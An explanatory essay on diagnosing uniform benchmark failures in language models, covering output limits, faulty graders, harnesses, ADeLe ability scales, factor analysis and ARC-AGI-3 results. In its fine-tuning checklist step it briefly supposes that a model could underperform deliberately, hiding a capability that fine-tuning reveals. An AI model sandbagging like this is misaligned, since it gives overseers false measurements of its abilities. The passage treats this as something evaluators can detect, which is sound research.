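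Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already answered an earlier version of these experiments in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that working with a shuffled alphabet requires counting to find each letter's position, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used code to find the positions without being told to, and then did about as well as people.

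This is good evidence that the shuffled puzzles weren't beyond GPT-4, but weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle. The prompt without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas with code GPT-4 usually reasoned at length first, which alone may have helped. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet. And counting doesn't obviously explain their finding that moving the blank in a grid of numbers away from its usual corner hurt the models but not people.

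### Limits on computation and output

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. This prevents it from solving many problems that need a long series of steps if it has to answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. It was given a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who had to buy larger jars because the "___ were too big". The model ranked "jars" higher after a few repetitions, but ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher after more.

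A limit on output can make a model fail almost uniformly. Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, tested GPT-5.2 on 75 short geometry and topology problems with different caps on output tokens, including reasoning tokens. It averaged 4% with a cap of 1,024 tokens and 76% with 32,768. Doubling the larger cap brought no improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 12% to 55% and then levelled off. A test at only the lowest cap would have suggested that GPT-5.2 could hardly do geometry. Because scores stopped rising, the remaining failures probably had some other cause.

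The same limit on response length can be harmless on one test and damaging on another. In Yang and Hou (2026), *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, three Qwen models could write up to 2,048 tokens. On competition mathematics, 49 of their 450 attempts hit the limit without a final answer, but none did on school science questions. Two DeepSeek models had five such cases in 300 mathematics attempts, and none when the limit was 8,192 tokens. With the higher limit, the scoring program marked three of those five right and two wrong. In a set of tests that mixes quick questions with long calculations, a model could therefore appear weak at the calculations only because of the limit.

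Output limits were also part of a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, now long superseded, on four puzzles whose size they could increase. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Models that reasoned before answering did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed on large ones however much computation they had.

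*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles. The scoring program marked every model as failing these puzzles, including any that correctly recognised them as unsolvable.

The Tower of Hanoi is difficult because the answer is long. If a move takes ten tokens to write and a model can write 64,000, it has room for the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks but not the 8,191 needed for 13. Even a model that understood the puzzle perfectly would then score zero on 13 or more disks if it had to list every move. Small errors also compound, as in any task with many steps. By the comment's arithmetic, a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9%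 right has a chance of less than 0.005%. This calculation assumes, as the comment notes, that a model can't recognise its limitations and adapt to them.

These objections account for some of the failures but not all. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates how the number of moves grows with puzzle size for the same kinds of puzzle. At size ten, the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves and a puzzle with jumping checkers takes 120. The number of moves for rearranging blocks grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, so output limits can't explain much of the failure on that puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* notes that the models used far fewer tokens once a puzzle was too hard for them. This looks more like giving up than reaching an output limit, although a model that could tell its answer wouldn't fit might also stop early.

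### Interference inside the model

A model can also contain a working method that something else in it overrides. The best evidence Millière and Rathkopf cite comes from small networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one such network still did badly on new sums after it had developed a general method, because memorised answers interfered. Its scores improved when further training removed those answers. Researchers found that other networks ran several methods side by side, some of them only approximate.

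Researchers could analyze these networks in detail because they were tiny, and nobody has shown in the same detail that interference makes a large model fail across many subjects. The real-life answers that models gave to KOR-Bench's counterfactual questions may be a mild case of interference. Changing the prompt can suggest interference, but Millière and Rathkopf think looking inside the model is the most direct way to check for it. Even that can mislead, because a mechanism researchers find in a large network may contribute little to its behavior.

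### Broken questions and faulty grading

Questions that every model fails are more likely than others to be broken. Suppose 5% of the questions in a test have a wrong answer key, and every available model fails those and the same 5% of the sound questions. Then about half of the questions that no model gets right are broken. If better models fail only 1% of the sound questions, the broken ones make up 84% of the questions that every model still fails.

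OpenAI found this pattern in February 2026, when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the test. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. In June the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of them. Experts had written or checked the questions in both tests, so even a carefully made battery may still contain errors.

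Scattered errors can't explain a uniform failure. If 42% of the items in the exceptions battery were broken, a capable model would still get most of the other 58% right. A fault in the test can produce 240 zeros only if it is in something all the items share. For example, the program that generates the answer key might apply the first exception but not the second. It would then list the oak and the holly as the answer for the trees, make the same mistake in the other 11 domains, and reject every correct answer. Scattered errors become a serious problem if researchers build a battery from questions that earlier models failed, because this selects broken questions from every field.

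Grading programs also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Yang and Hou gave three language models 164 mathematics answers that their grading program had not accepted, and all three judged 118 of them correct. The DeepSeek models scored 7.9 points below the Qwen models under the program's grading, but 6.9 points above them when the unanimously accepted answers were counted as correct. Part of this reversal comes from uneven checking, since the judges received nearly all of DeepSeek's rejected answers at the token limit used for this comparison but less than a third of Qwen's. The judges could also share mistakes, although all three classified 100 control answers correctly.

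### What to try before concluding that the capability is missing

The steps below start with the test, then cover changes that don't modify the model, and end with retraining. Researchers should try each change on a few items and confirm any success on new ones, because one prompt out of 20 may work by luck. They should also try combining changes, since a model may need both a calculator and enough tokens to use it.

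1. Confirm that people can solve the items with the same instructions and the facts in front of them. If they can, the task is possible and the instructions make sense to a person. If specialists can't, the model's zeros are no evidence against it.

2. Read transcripts of the failed attempts. A correct answer that the grader missed is already a success. Vira and Harris had a model sort failures by type, and it classed 68% of GPT-5.2's failures without tools as refusals or empty answers, which Harding and Sharadin would not count as attempts.

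3. Audit the items and the grader. If the score rises after corrections, the model could do the task all along and needed no help. One useful check is to put answers of known quality through the grader. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, used 21 runs with known outcomes, and also made sure that a program that does nothing would fail.

4. Change the answer format, for instance by offering options or comparing the probabilities of different answers. Success shows that the model can tell the right answer from the alternatives on offer, though it may still be unable to produce it.

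5. Add examples to the prompt, beginning with easy ones. Two examples of "tag only the conifers" show the model what an answer looks like but can't teach it to handle a second exception. If it then solves the full items, it had misunderstood the task. If it needs fully worked examples, it may have learned the method from the prompt.

6. Raise the token budget and let the model reason before it answers. Success shows that the old limit was hiding the capability. The researchers should keep raising the budget until the score levels off. They should also try another *harness*, the software that presents tasks, manages the model's context and collects its answers, because ARC Prize got very different scores from GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with two harnesses.

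7. Supply tools. Success shows what the model and the tool can do together, so it matters which part of the work the tool does. Code that only finds positions in an alphabet leaves the analogy to the model. But in one of Vira and Harris's tasks, which asks for a particular way of joining points into triangles, tools raised GPT-5.2's score from 16% to 64%, and a single call to a software library can do all the geometry. Tools can also get in the way. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 100% to 50% on a set of ten topology problems when it had them.

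8. Sample repeatedly. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so repetition can reveal a weak ability that a single attempt would miss. One success isn't reliable success, however, and random lists of trees would also include the right one in about 79% of such trials. Repetition doesn't remove an obstacle that is there on every attempt, either. Lia and Roy Dipta gave models errands in simulated apps and planted hazards such as misleading messages and unclear error reports. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of the tasks in one try without the hazards, but only 44% with them when it had four tries at each.

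9. Fine-tune the model, that is, train it further, on a few domains and test it on the rest. Success in the other domains shows that it hasn't merely memorised answers about trees or instruments.

Success in new domains after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show whether training revealed the capability or taught it. Suppose researchers train a model on full items from botany, music and chess, and it then passes in the other nine domains. All 12 domains use the same three rules, so the training may have taught the model a procedure that it could use in any of them.

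A cleaner test is to train the model only on the easy items, which have no exceptions to exceptions. If it then passes the full items, the training can't have taught it how exceptions to exceptions work, so it probably already had the ability and needed practice with the format. If only training on full items helps, a jump in scores after ten or twenty examples suggests that the model already had most of what it needed, while a slow climb over thousands suggests that the training taught it the ability.

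If a model's score jumps after fine-tuning on twenty examples, it may have learned the procedure from those examples rather than already having the ability. Researchers can check this by giving the same training to a model that very probably lacks the ability, such as a copy saved early in pretraining. If that copy learns the task just as quickly, the jump is weak evidence of what the original model could do. A model could also underperform deliberately. Better prompts and larger budgets may then not change its score, even though fine-tuning on correct answers does.

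## Inferring a capability from the pattern of scores

Suppose a model solves every easy item in the exceptions battery and none of the full ones. If researchers give it 240 of each kind, it averages 50%. If they give it 60 easy items and 240 full ones, the same model averages 20%. An average score depends on both the model and the test, so a low one can come from a weak model or from a hard selection of items. The pattern of successes and failures is more informative, provided the researchers know what each item requires.

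### Rating what each item requires

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a set of rated test items and a method for estimating abilities from them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and published a revised version under the same title in *Nature* in 2026. A rater first judges how much of each ability and each kind of knowledge an item requires, on 18 scales.

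| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences, including medicine and law; everyday life; formal sciences, such as mathematics; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
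| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality; volume |

Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the web. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. A question with ten simple sums has a higher volume rating than a question with one, because it offers more chances to slip, but its quantitative rating is the same because it needs no more skill with numbers. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, such as 75% with four options.

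Each scale runs from 0, for an item that makes no such demand, to 5 or more. The levels are defined by human performance. At level *l*, there should be a better than 95% chance that at least one person in a group of 10ˡ would answer correctly. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, about 3% of people could manage level 2 and about 0.3% could manage level 3. Not every rating fits this principle. As an illustration, the preprint suggests level 4 on modelling other minds for a test in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look. Most five-year-olds pass this test, but only about three people in 10,000 should pass a level 4 item.

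Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items, taken from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, on all 18 scales. Collecting these 289,944 ratings from people would have cost far too much. As a check, five people rated a sample of the items using the same written instructions. The index of agreement among them averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales, where 0.7 is usually considered good. The five then settled on joint ratings through the Delphi method, a structured way for experts to reach a consensus. Agreement between the joint ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86.

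The preprint describes the 0.86 as the same agreement index in one place and as a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because a rank correlation would stay high even if GPT-4o rated every item one level too hard, and every ability would then come out one level too high.

### From ratings to an ability

Next, Zhou and colleagues run a model on all the items and analyze the results one scale at a time. Hardly any items make only one kind of demand, and the researchers can't cover every combination of demands, since 18 scales with six levels each have about 100 trillion combinations. So for each scale, they remove items rated higher on any other scale. To find out how a model does at level 2 of identifying relevant information, they keep items rated 2 on that scale and no more than 2 on any other. They leave out one medical question rated 2 on that scale but 5 for knowledge of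 applied sciences, because a model that gets it wrong probably does so for lack of medical knowledge.

They then work out the share of correct answers at each level and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that here slopes downwards:

P(success at level *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*x* − *m*)))

Here *k* is the steepness, and *m* is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Psychologists traditionally use *m* as the measure of ability. A model with an ability of 4 therefore solves about half of the items at level 4, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

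For the open model Llama 3.1 405B and knowledge of natural sciences, about 3,785 of the 16,108 items remained after the removals. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability came out at 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest of these items 500 times would lower the average to below 40%, but would not change the success rate at each level or the ability of 4.3. When they removed nearly redundant items, which cut the collection to 6,179, the models' abilities came out much the same.

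The removal rule keeps items whose highest demands are tied. An item rated 3 for logical reasoning, volume and verbal comprehension counts towards all three curves, and a failure on it lowers all three. If most of the hard logic items are also long, a model that merely loses its place in long questions will seem poor at logic. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on how demands happen to occur together in the collection.

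### Comparing abilities with demands

Once a model has an ability on every scale, researchers can set its profile against the demands of a single item. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four scales:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's abilities | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demands | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The model has more than enough ability on the first, third and fourth scales, but on the second it has 2 where the item requires 4. We therefore predict that it will fail because its second ability is too low. If the item required only 2 on that scale, the model would solve items like it about half the time. Comparing averages would wrongly suggest that the model will succeed, since its abilities average 2.25 and the item's demands average only 1.25.

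This comparison assumes that a strong ability can't make up for a weak one. That is often true, since knowing more botany doesn't help a model that can't apply an exception. But some tasks can be done in two ways. A person can recognise a friend by face or by voice, so poor light matters little if the friend is talking. For a task like that, a prediction of failure based on one low ability may be wrong.

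The ratings also show what existing tests measure. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks either include demands their makers did not intend or lack a range of levels on the demands they did intend. TempReason is meant to test only reasoning about time, and TruthQuest only working out who is lying, but both also have high demands on other scales. Tests such as Date Arithmetic and TimeQA have low demands throughout. Most benchmarks require no spatial reasoning or modelling of other minds, so a model that lacked either could still score highly on them.

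To predict success on single items, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models. It takes an item's ratings and estimates the chance that the model will get the item right. A common way to score such estimates is to pick one item that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and ask how often the program gave the first a higher chance. Coin-flipping would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The *Nature* supplement gives the results for a version that uses only six of the 19 ratings:

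| Model | Items answered correctly | Score on tasks seen in training | Score on new tasks | Score on new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Using all 19 ratings generally adds between 0.01 and 0.03. For GPT-4o, the six-rating program's estimated chances were off by an average of about 1 percentage point for familiar tasks, 4 for new tasks and 6 for new benchmarks. According to the preprint, programs that learned directly from the text of the questions ranked familiar items about as well but did clearly worse on new tasks and benchmarks. The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, but the comparison of prediction methods doesn't depend on the models being current.

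Good prediction doesn't show that the named abilities determined the scores. A program that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability also predicted fairly well. Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of the success on popular benchmarks depends on how familiar, long and guessable the questions are.

### When the curve never reaches 50%

A model that fails every item has no tested level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose the full items in the exceptions battery have a rating of 3 for logical reasoning, and a model fails all 240. Its success rate must have dropped below 50% before level 3, but a curve that drops at level 2.5 fits the results as well as one that stays at zero at every level. The data give only an upper bound on the model's ability, and that bound is useful only if the researchers included easy items.

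If the easy items have a rating of 1 and the model passes them, its ability lies between 1 and 3. Items with a rating of 2 would narrow the range further. If the model fails the easy items, its ability is below 1. Without easy items, the test shows only that its ability is below 3, which by the scale's definition is also true of more than 99% of people.

A fitted curve will nevertheless produce a number. To keep ability from going negative, Zhou and colleagues define it as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. For the logistic curve above, with P₀ as the success rate at level 0, the area works out as

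area = −ln(1 − P₀) / *k*

For a model that starts close to 100%, this is almost the same as the 50% point. For a weak one it isn't. With *k* = 1:

| Success at level 0 | Level at which success is 50% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 20% | none | 0.2 |

The model in the last row solves fewer than half of the items at every level, so its ability of 0.2 isn't the level at which it solves half. When a model scores zero at every level tested, even the area is a guess, because the data don't determine P₀ or *k*. Zhou and colleagues' fitting procedure adds an artificial zero at level 20 to make sure that curves slope down, but this can't help here because all the candidate curves are already at zero by then.

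At the left end of the curve, an item at level 0 on every scale would require nothing, so any model that understood that it had to answer should get it right. Some early models' curves start far below 100%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor understanding of instructions. They suggest treating the starting value as a kind of base reliability, separate from the demands. A broken answer format would also lower the starting value, on all 18 curves at once. Low starts on every curve therefore suggest a shared obstacle, but only roughly, because the collection contains no items at level 0 and the starting values come from extending the curves.

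In the exceptions battery, the knowledge ratings would differ between domains, while the ratings for logical reasoning, volume and verbal comprehension would stay nearly the same. Any of these three demands could therefore explain a failure in all 12 domains. The researchers can separate them by changing one demand at a time. For example, listing two trees instead of six reduces the volume without changing the rules.

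### Inferring several abilities at once

ADeLe estimates each ability from its own curve. John Burden and colleagues proposed estimating abilities together, using a statistical model called a *measurement layout*. As Zhou and colleagues describe the method, researchers specify how a system's hidden abilities and an item's demands determine the chance of success. They then use Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible set of abilities and updates it after every result. Researchers can also use the updated probabilities to predict results on new items.

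A small example shows why it helps to infer them together. Suppose a model may be strong or weak at each of three abilities, namely recalling facts, applying exceptions and keeping track of a long list. Before any testing, each has a 50% chance of being weak, independently of the others. Every task needs two of the abilities. The model has a 90% chance of passing if it is strong at both, and a 10% chance otherwise. It gets these results:

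- recalling facts and applying exceptions: fail
- recalling facts and tracking a list: pass
- applying exceptions and tracking a list: fail

There are eight possible profiles, from strong at everything to weak at everything. If the model is weak only at exceptions, these three results have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If it is strong at everything, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The probability is also 0.009 if the model is weak only at recalling facts or only at tracking a list. For each of the four profiles with two or three weaknesses, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. The eight probabilities add up to 1.08.

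Dividing each by that total gives the updated probabilities. The four profiles that are weak at exceptions account for 0.972 of the 1.08, so the probability of that weakness has risen from 50% to 90%. The probabilities of weakness at recalling facts and at tracking a list have each fallen to 23%. No single result could have produced these changes, because each failure had two possible weaknesses behind it, and it took the pass to make one of each pair unlikely.

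If the model fails all three tasks, the same calculation gives each ability a 72% chance of being weak. The failures make every weakness more likely but don't show which ability is responsible, and repeating the same three tasks in more domains wouldn't change that. Passing a task that needed only facts and list-tracking would help, because a weakness with exceptions would again be the most likely explanation. So researchers who expect a uniform failure should include tasks that use the same supporting abilities but not the one they are testing.

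A real measurement layout uses graded abilities instead of just strong and weak ones, along with ADeLe-style demand levels or measured features of the task. It gives a range of probabilities instead of a single number, which is an advantage here. When every score is zero, the range stays wide below the easiest level tested, and its shape there comes mostly from the starting assumptions. But the calculation can only attribute failures to causes that someone included in it. If nobody includes a faulty grading program as a possible cause, the failures it produces will count against the model's abilities.

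### Whether one capability lies behind the scores

These methods start from a list of abilities that researchers drew up in advance. *Factor analysis* tries to find the list in the scores. It takes many models' results on many tests and looks for a few hidden variables that would explain why the results rise and fall together. In the simplest version,

**x** = L**f** + **e**

where **x** is the list of one model's test scores, **f** is its standing on the hidden factors, L is a table of how strongly each test depends on each factor, and **e** is error. If one factor explained nearly all the differences in score across 12 domains, it would be tempting to call that factor the capability that the battery measures.

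Ryan Burnell and colleagues first tried this with language models in 2023, using 29 models and the tasks in HELM, a large test suite. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the statistical fit fell short of the usual standards, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models. The comprehension factor also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

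David Ilić and Gilles Gignac followed in 2024 with a study of 591 open models. They tried to confirm that the scores reflected separate abilities, such as reasoning, quantitative knowledge and reading, like those in a leading theory of human intelligence, but that structure did not fit the data. They found one general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Model size explained about a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

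A more recent study gives much the same result. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. It was the only factor they kept after parallel analysis, which discards factors no larger than those expected from random data.

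They also ran ten models on adapted versions of three psychological tests, including Raven's matrices, where the subject works out which pattern completes a grid. The models' average scores on the three tests correlated strongly with their average benchmark scores (0.86). But the correlation between the image version of Raven's matrices and the benchmark average was only 0.09, so models that did well in general did not reliably do well on it. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, but a strong general factor in ten benchmarks still needn't extend to an eleventh test.

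### Whether the general factor is weakening

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor had changed over time. The G in the title refers to *g*, the general factor in human intelligence research. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025, although only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. He used principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation.

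For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40% to 60% in people. But later models tend to be better at everything, which makes scores rise together whatever the models have in common. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark's scores, the share fell to 77%, which still indicates a strong general factor.

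The "fall" in the title is the decline over time in the share of variation captured by the first component. On four benchmarks, that share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models after that. Krakauer links the decline to specialisation, as laboratories began to build models that reason at length or rely on tools.

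The last of these figures is very weak evidence. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, the first component was 64% or more about one time in 20, and a result that high is even more likely by chance with four models. He accepts that the apparent second factor in the last period is unconfirmed. The earlier decline, from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, has better support, since each period includes seven models and the general factor is larger than chance in both. Krakauer attributes this drop to real divergence between models, but seven models are few, and saturation could be part of the cause. As models approach full marks on a test, their scores bunch together at the top, and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences.

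### What a common factor can't show

A factor may reflect the size of the models rather than a shared capability. Unlike people, language models have a published size that predicts most of their test results. Kearns, in a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that standard factor analysis leaves this out, so the dominant factor it extracts is largely a stand-in for size. Methods from computer science do account for size or earlier scores when predicting results, but they treat every quirk of a benchmark as part of the model's ability.

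His "structured capabilities model" links the three in order:

size → capabilities → scores, with some error

Increasing an AI model's size can improve several capabilities at once, and each capability then affects scores on the tests that depend on it. Kearns fitted a statistical model with this structure to open AI models' results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench. He reports that it removed the dominant factor and, after accounting for complexity, fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

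Researchers can use this approach to check a battery's construct validity with numbers. If the exceptions battery measures one capability, models of the same size that do better on its botany items should also do better on its tax items. The botany scores should also correlate more strongly with the tax scores than with scores on a quiz about trees. If the correlation between botany and tax scores disappears among models of the same size, the common factor was mostly size. Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping collections of web text, which could also make their scores rise and fall together.

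Even a factor that survives such checks describes differences between models, which need not reflect the structure inside any one of them. Suppose a small model was trained on little text about botany or tax law and a large one was trained on a lot about both. Across many such pairs, scores in the two subjects will rise together almost perfectly. But the two bodies of knowledge may be unconnected inside the large model, and training that damaged one might leave the other intact. Psychologists had this argument over *g* more than a century ago. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests will correlate, even without a general ability, if each draws on a different but overlapping sample of many small processes.

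The results also depend on which models are in the sample. Burnell's group found three factors, while Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor, within about a year of each other. Zhou and colleagues think the most likely reason is the change of models. ADeLe avoids this problem because it estimates a model's abilities from that model's results alone.

For uniform failure, the most serious limit is arithmetical. Factor analysis works on correlations, and the correlation between two tests is

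r = covariance of the two scores / (spread of the first × spread of the second)

If all 156 models scored zero on the exceptions battery, their scores would have no variance and no covariance with any other test. Its correlations with the other tests would be undefined, because computing them would mean dividing zero by zero. Researchers would have to exclude the battery from the analysis, and the remaining ten benchmarks would yield the same factor with the same 75%. A capability that every model lacks, or that every model has completely mastered, can't appear as a factor because it doesn't vary between models.

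A finding that one factor explains most of the variation is therefore no evidence against a gap common to all models, nor can it confirm one. Factor analysis becomes useful when only some models fail everywhere, because researchers can then see whether the models that pass in one domain also pass in the others.

### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should stop searching for a hidden trait. They separate three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence. *Generality* is the aim of building systems that do well at many tasks, *stability* is the belief that some fixed set of tasks captures what matters, and *realism* is the belief that intelligence is a real property that produces success. They argue that evaluators need only generality. As evidence against tests of intelligence, they show that models'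 results on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't match their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on everyday language tasks.

They first define generality as a model's average performance over tasks drawn from some specified range. This has the attraction of being measurable without any theory of the mind, and a random draw of domains, like the one for the exceptions battery, is a way to estimate it. But as Dhar and colleagues point out, two models with the same average can behave very differently. One may fail only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. So they also consider how success changes with difficulty. If ψ(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, and *h̄* is the average difficulty weighted by success, they define

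spread² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

and take generality as 1/spread. The idea is that a general system handles everything up to some difficulty and then fails cleanly, while a specialised one has scattered successes.

The formula for generality doesn't match the idea of generality. For example, one model might solve every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond. Its spread is √(1000/12), or 9.1, and its generality is 0.11. A second model might solve a random tenth of the tasks up to difficulty 10. Its curve is a tenth as high, so its spread is 2.9 and its generality is 0.35. The unreliable model is therefore about three times as general as the reliable one by this formula.

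A better version would measure how much the breaking point varies from task to task. For a curve that never rises with difficulty, the variance of the breaking point is 2∫*h*ψ d*h* − (∫ψ d*h*)². This is 0 for the first model, which always breaks at 10, and 9 for the second.

Neither version works for a model that fails everything. Its curve is zero throughout, so its spread is zero by both formulas and its generality is infinite or undefined. Consistency has to be paired with a measure of how much the model can do, such as the area under the curve.

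Dhar and colleagues' case is strongest when the purpose is practical. A company that wants one model for tax questions, recipes and chess lessons can measure how well and how evenly it does on samples of each, without knowing whether a single ability lies behind the results. The argument from uniform failure needs more evidence, because it concludes with a claim about what a model would do under better conditions, and average performance under the test's conditions doesn't show that. But this claim doesn't require realism about intelligence, because several different mechanisms could produce reliable success.

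## What became of earlier failures across the board

In the best-documented cases, language models took six months to two years to overcome failures that had looked like fundamental limits. In some cases, newer models were better. In others, testers stopped deleting a model's memory, let it reason for longer, or trained it on similar puzzles.

If a 2026 model passes a test that a 2024 model failed, the earlier verdict that the 2024 model lacked the capability may still be correct. That verdict was wrong only if the 2024 model itself could have passed. To show that it could have, researchers have to retest the same model under different conditions.

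### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, began the ARC-AGI series in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "paint the largest shape red", and apply it to a new grid.

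ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games instead. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26%, and took this to show a gap between following instructions and being able to explore, learn and adapt. After a rescoring in April, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time of release, had a score of 0.50%.

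ARC Prize doesn't score players by the share of games they win. It compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the median for people who finished it, so a win that takes far more actions earns little. Models scored far below people in March, but people don't average 100% by this measure either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score on the public games at 48%.

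Scores then rose quickly. The September figures in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report by Faisal (2026) on the foundation's annual results.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
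| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### Playing without a memory

The two harnesses differ mainly in what a model can remember from one move to the next. OpenAI investigated this in July, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on simple games. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so the model lost any plan that wasn't in the notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

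OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cutting with *compaction*, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. The model was the same, so much of its earlier failure came from a shared obstacle. But OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and 38.3% is still below its own estimate for people.

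ARC Prize had already studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the foundation found three error patterns that explained why both models scored below 1%. OpenAI saw similar confusion in Sol's attempts but traced much of it to the harness. Transcripts show where a model goes wrong, but an effect of the harness can look like a flaw in the model. OpenAI gave no score for GPT-5.5 with the new settings, so the harness's effect on that model's 0.4% score is unknown.

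ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The foundation argues that the Standard harness gives models all the information they need to solve each game, treats every company's model alike, and sets conditions that a truly general AI should be able to handle. OpenAI wants tests to use the same settings as its customers.

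ARC Prize has the better argument when the goal is to compare companies, but the adapter is more informative about whether a model can play these games at all, since success under one set of conditions is enough to show that it can. GPT-6 Astra evidently can play them, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

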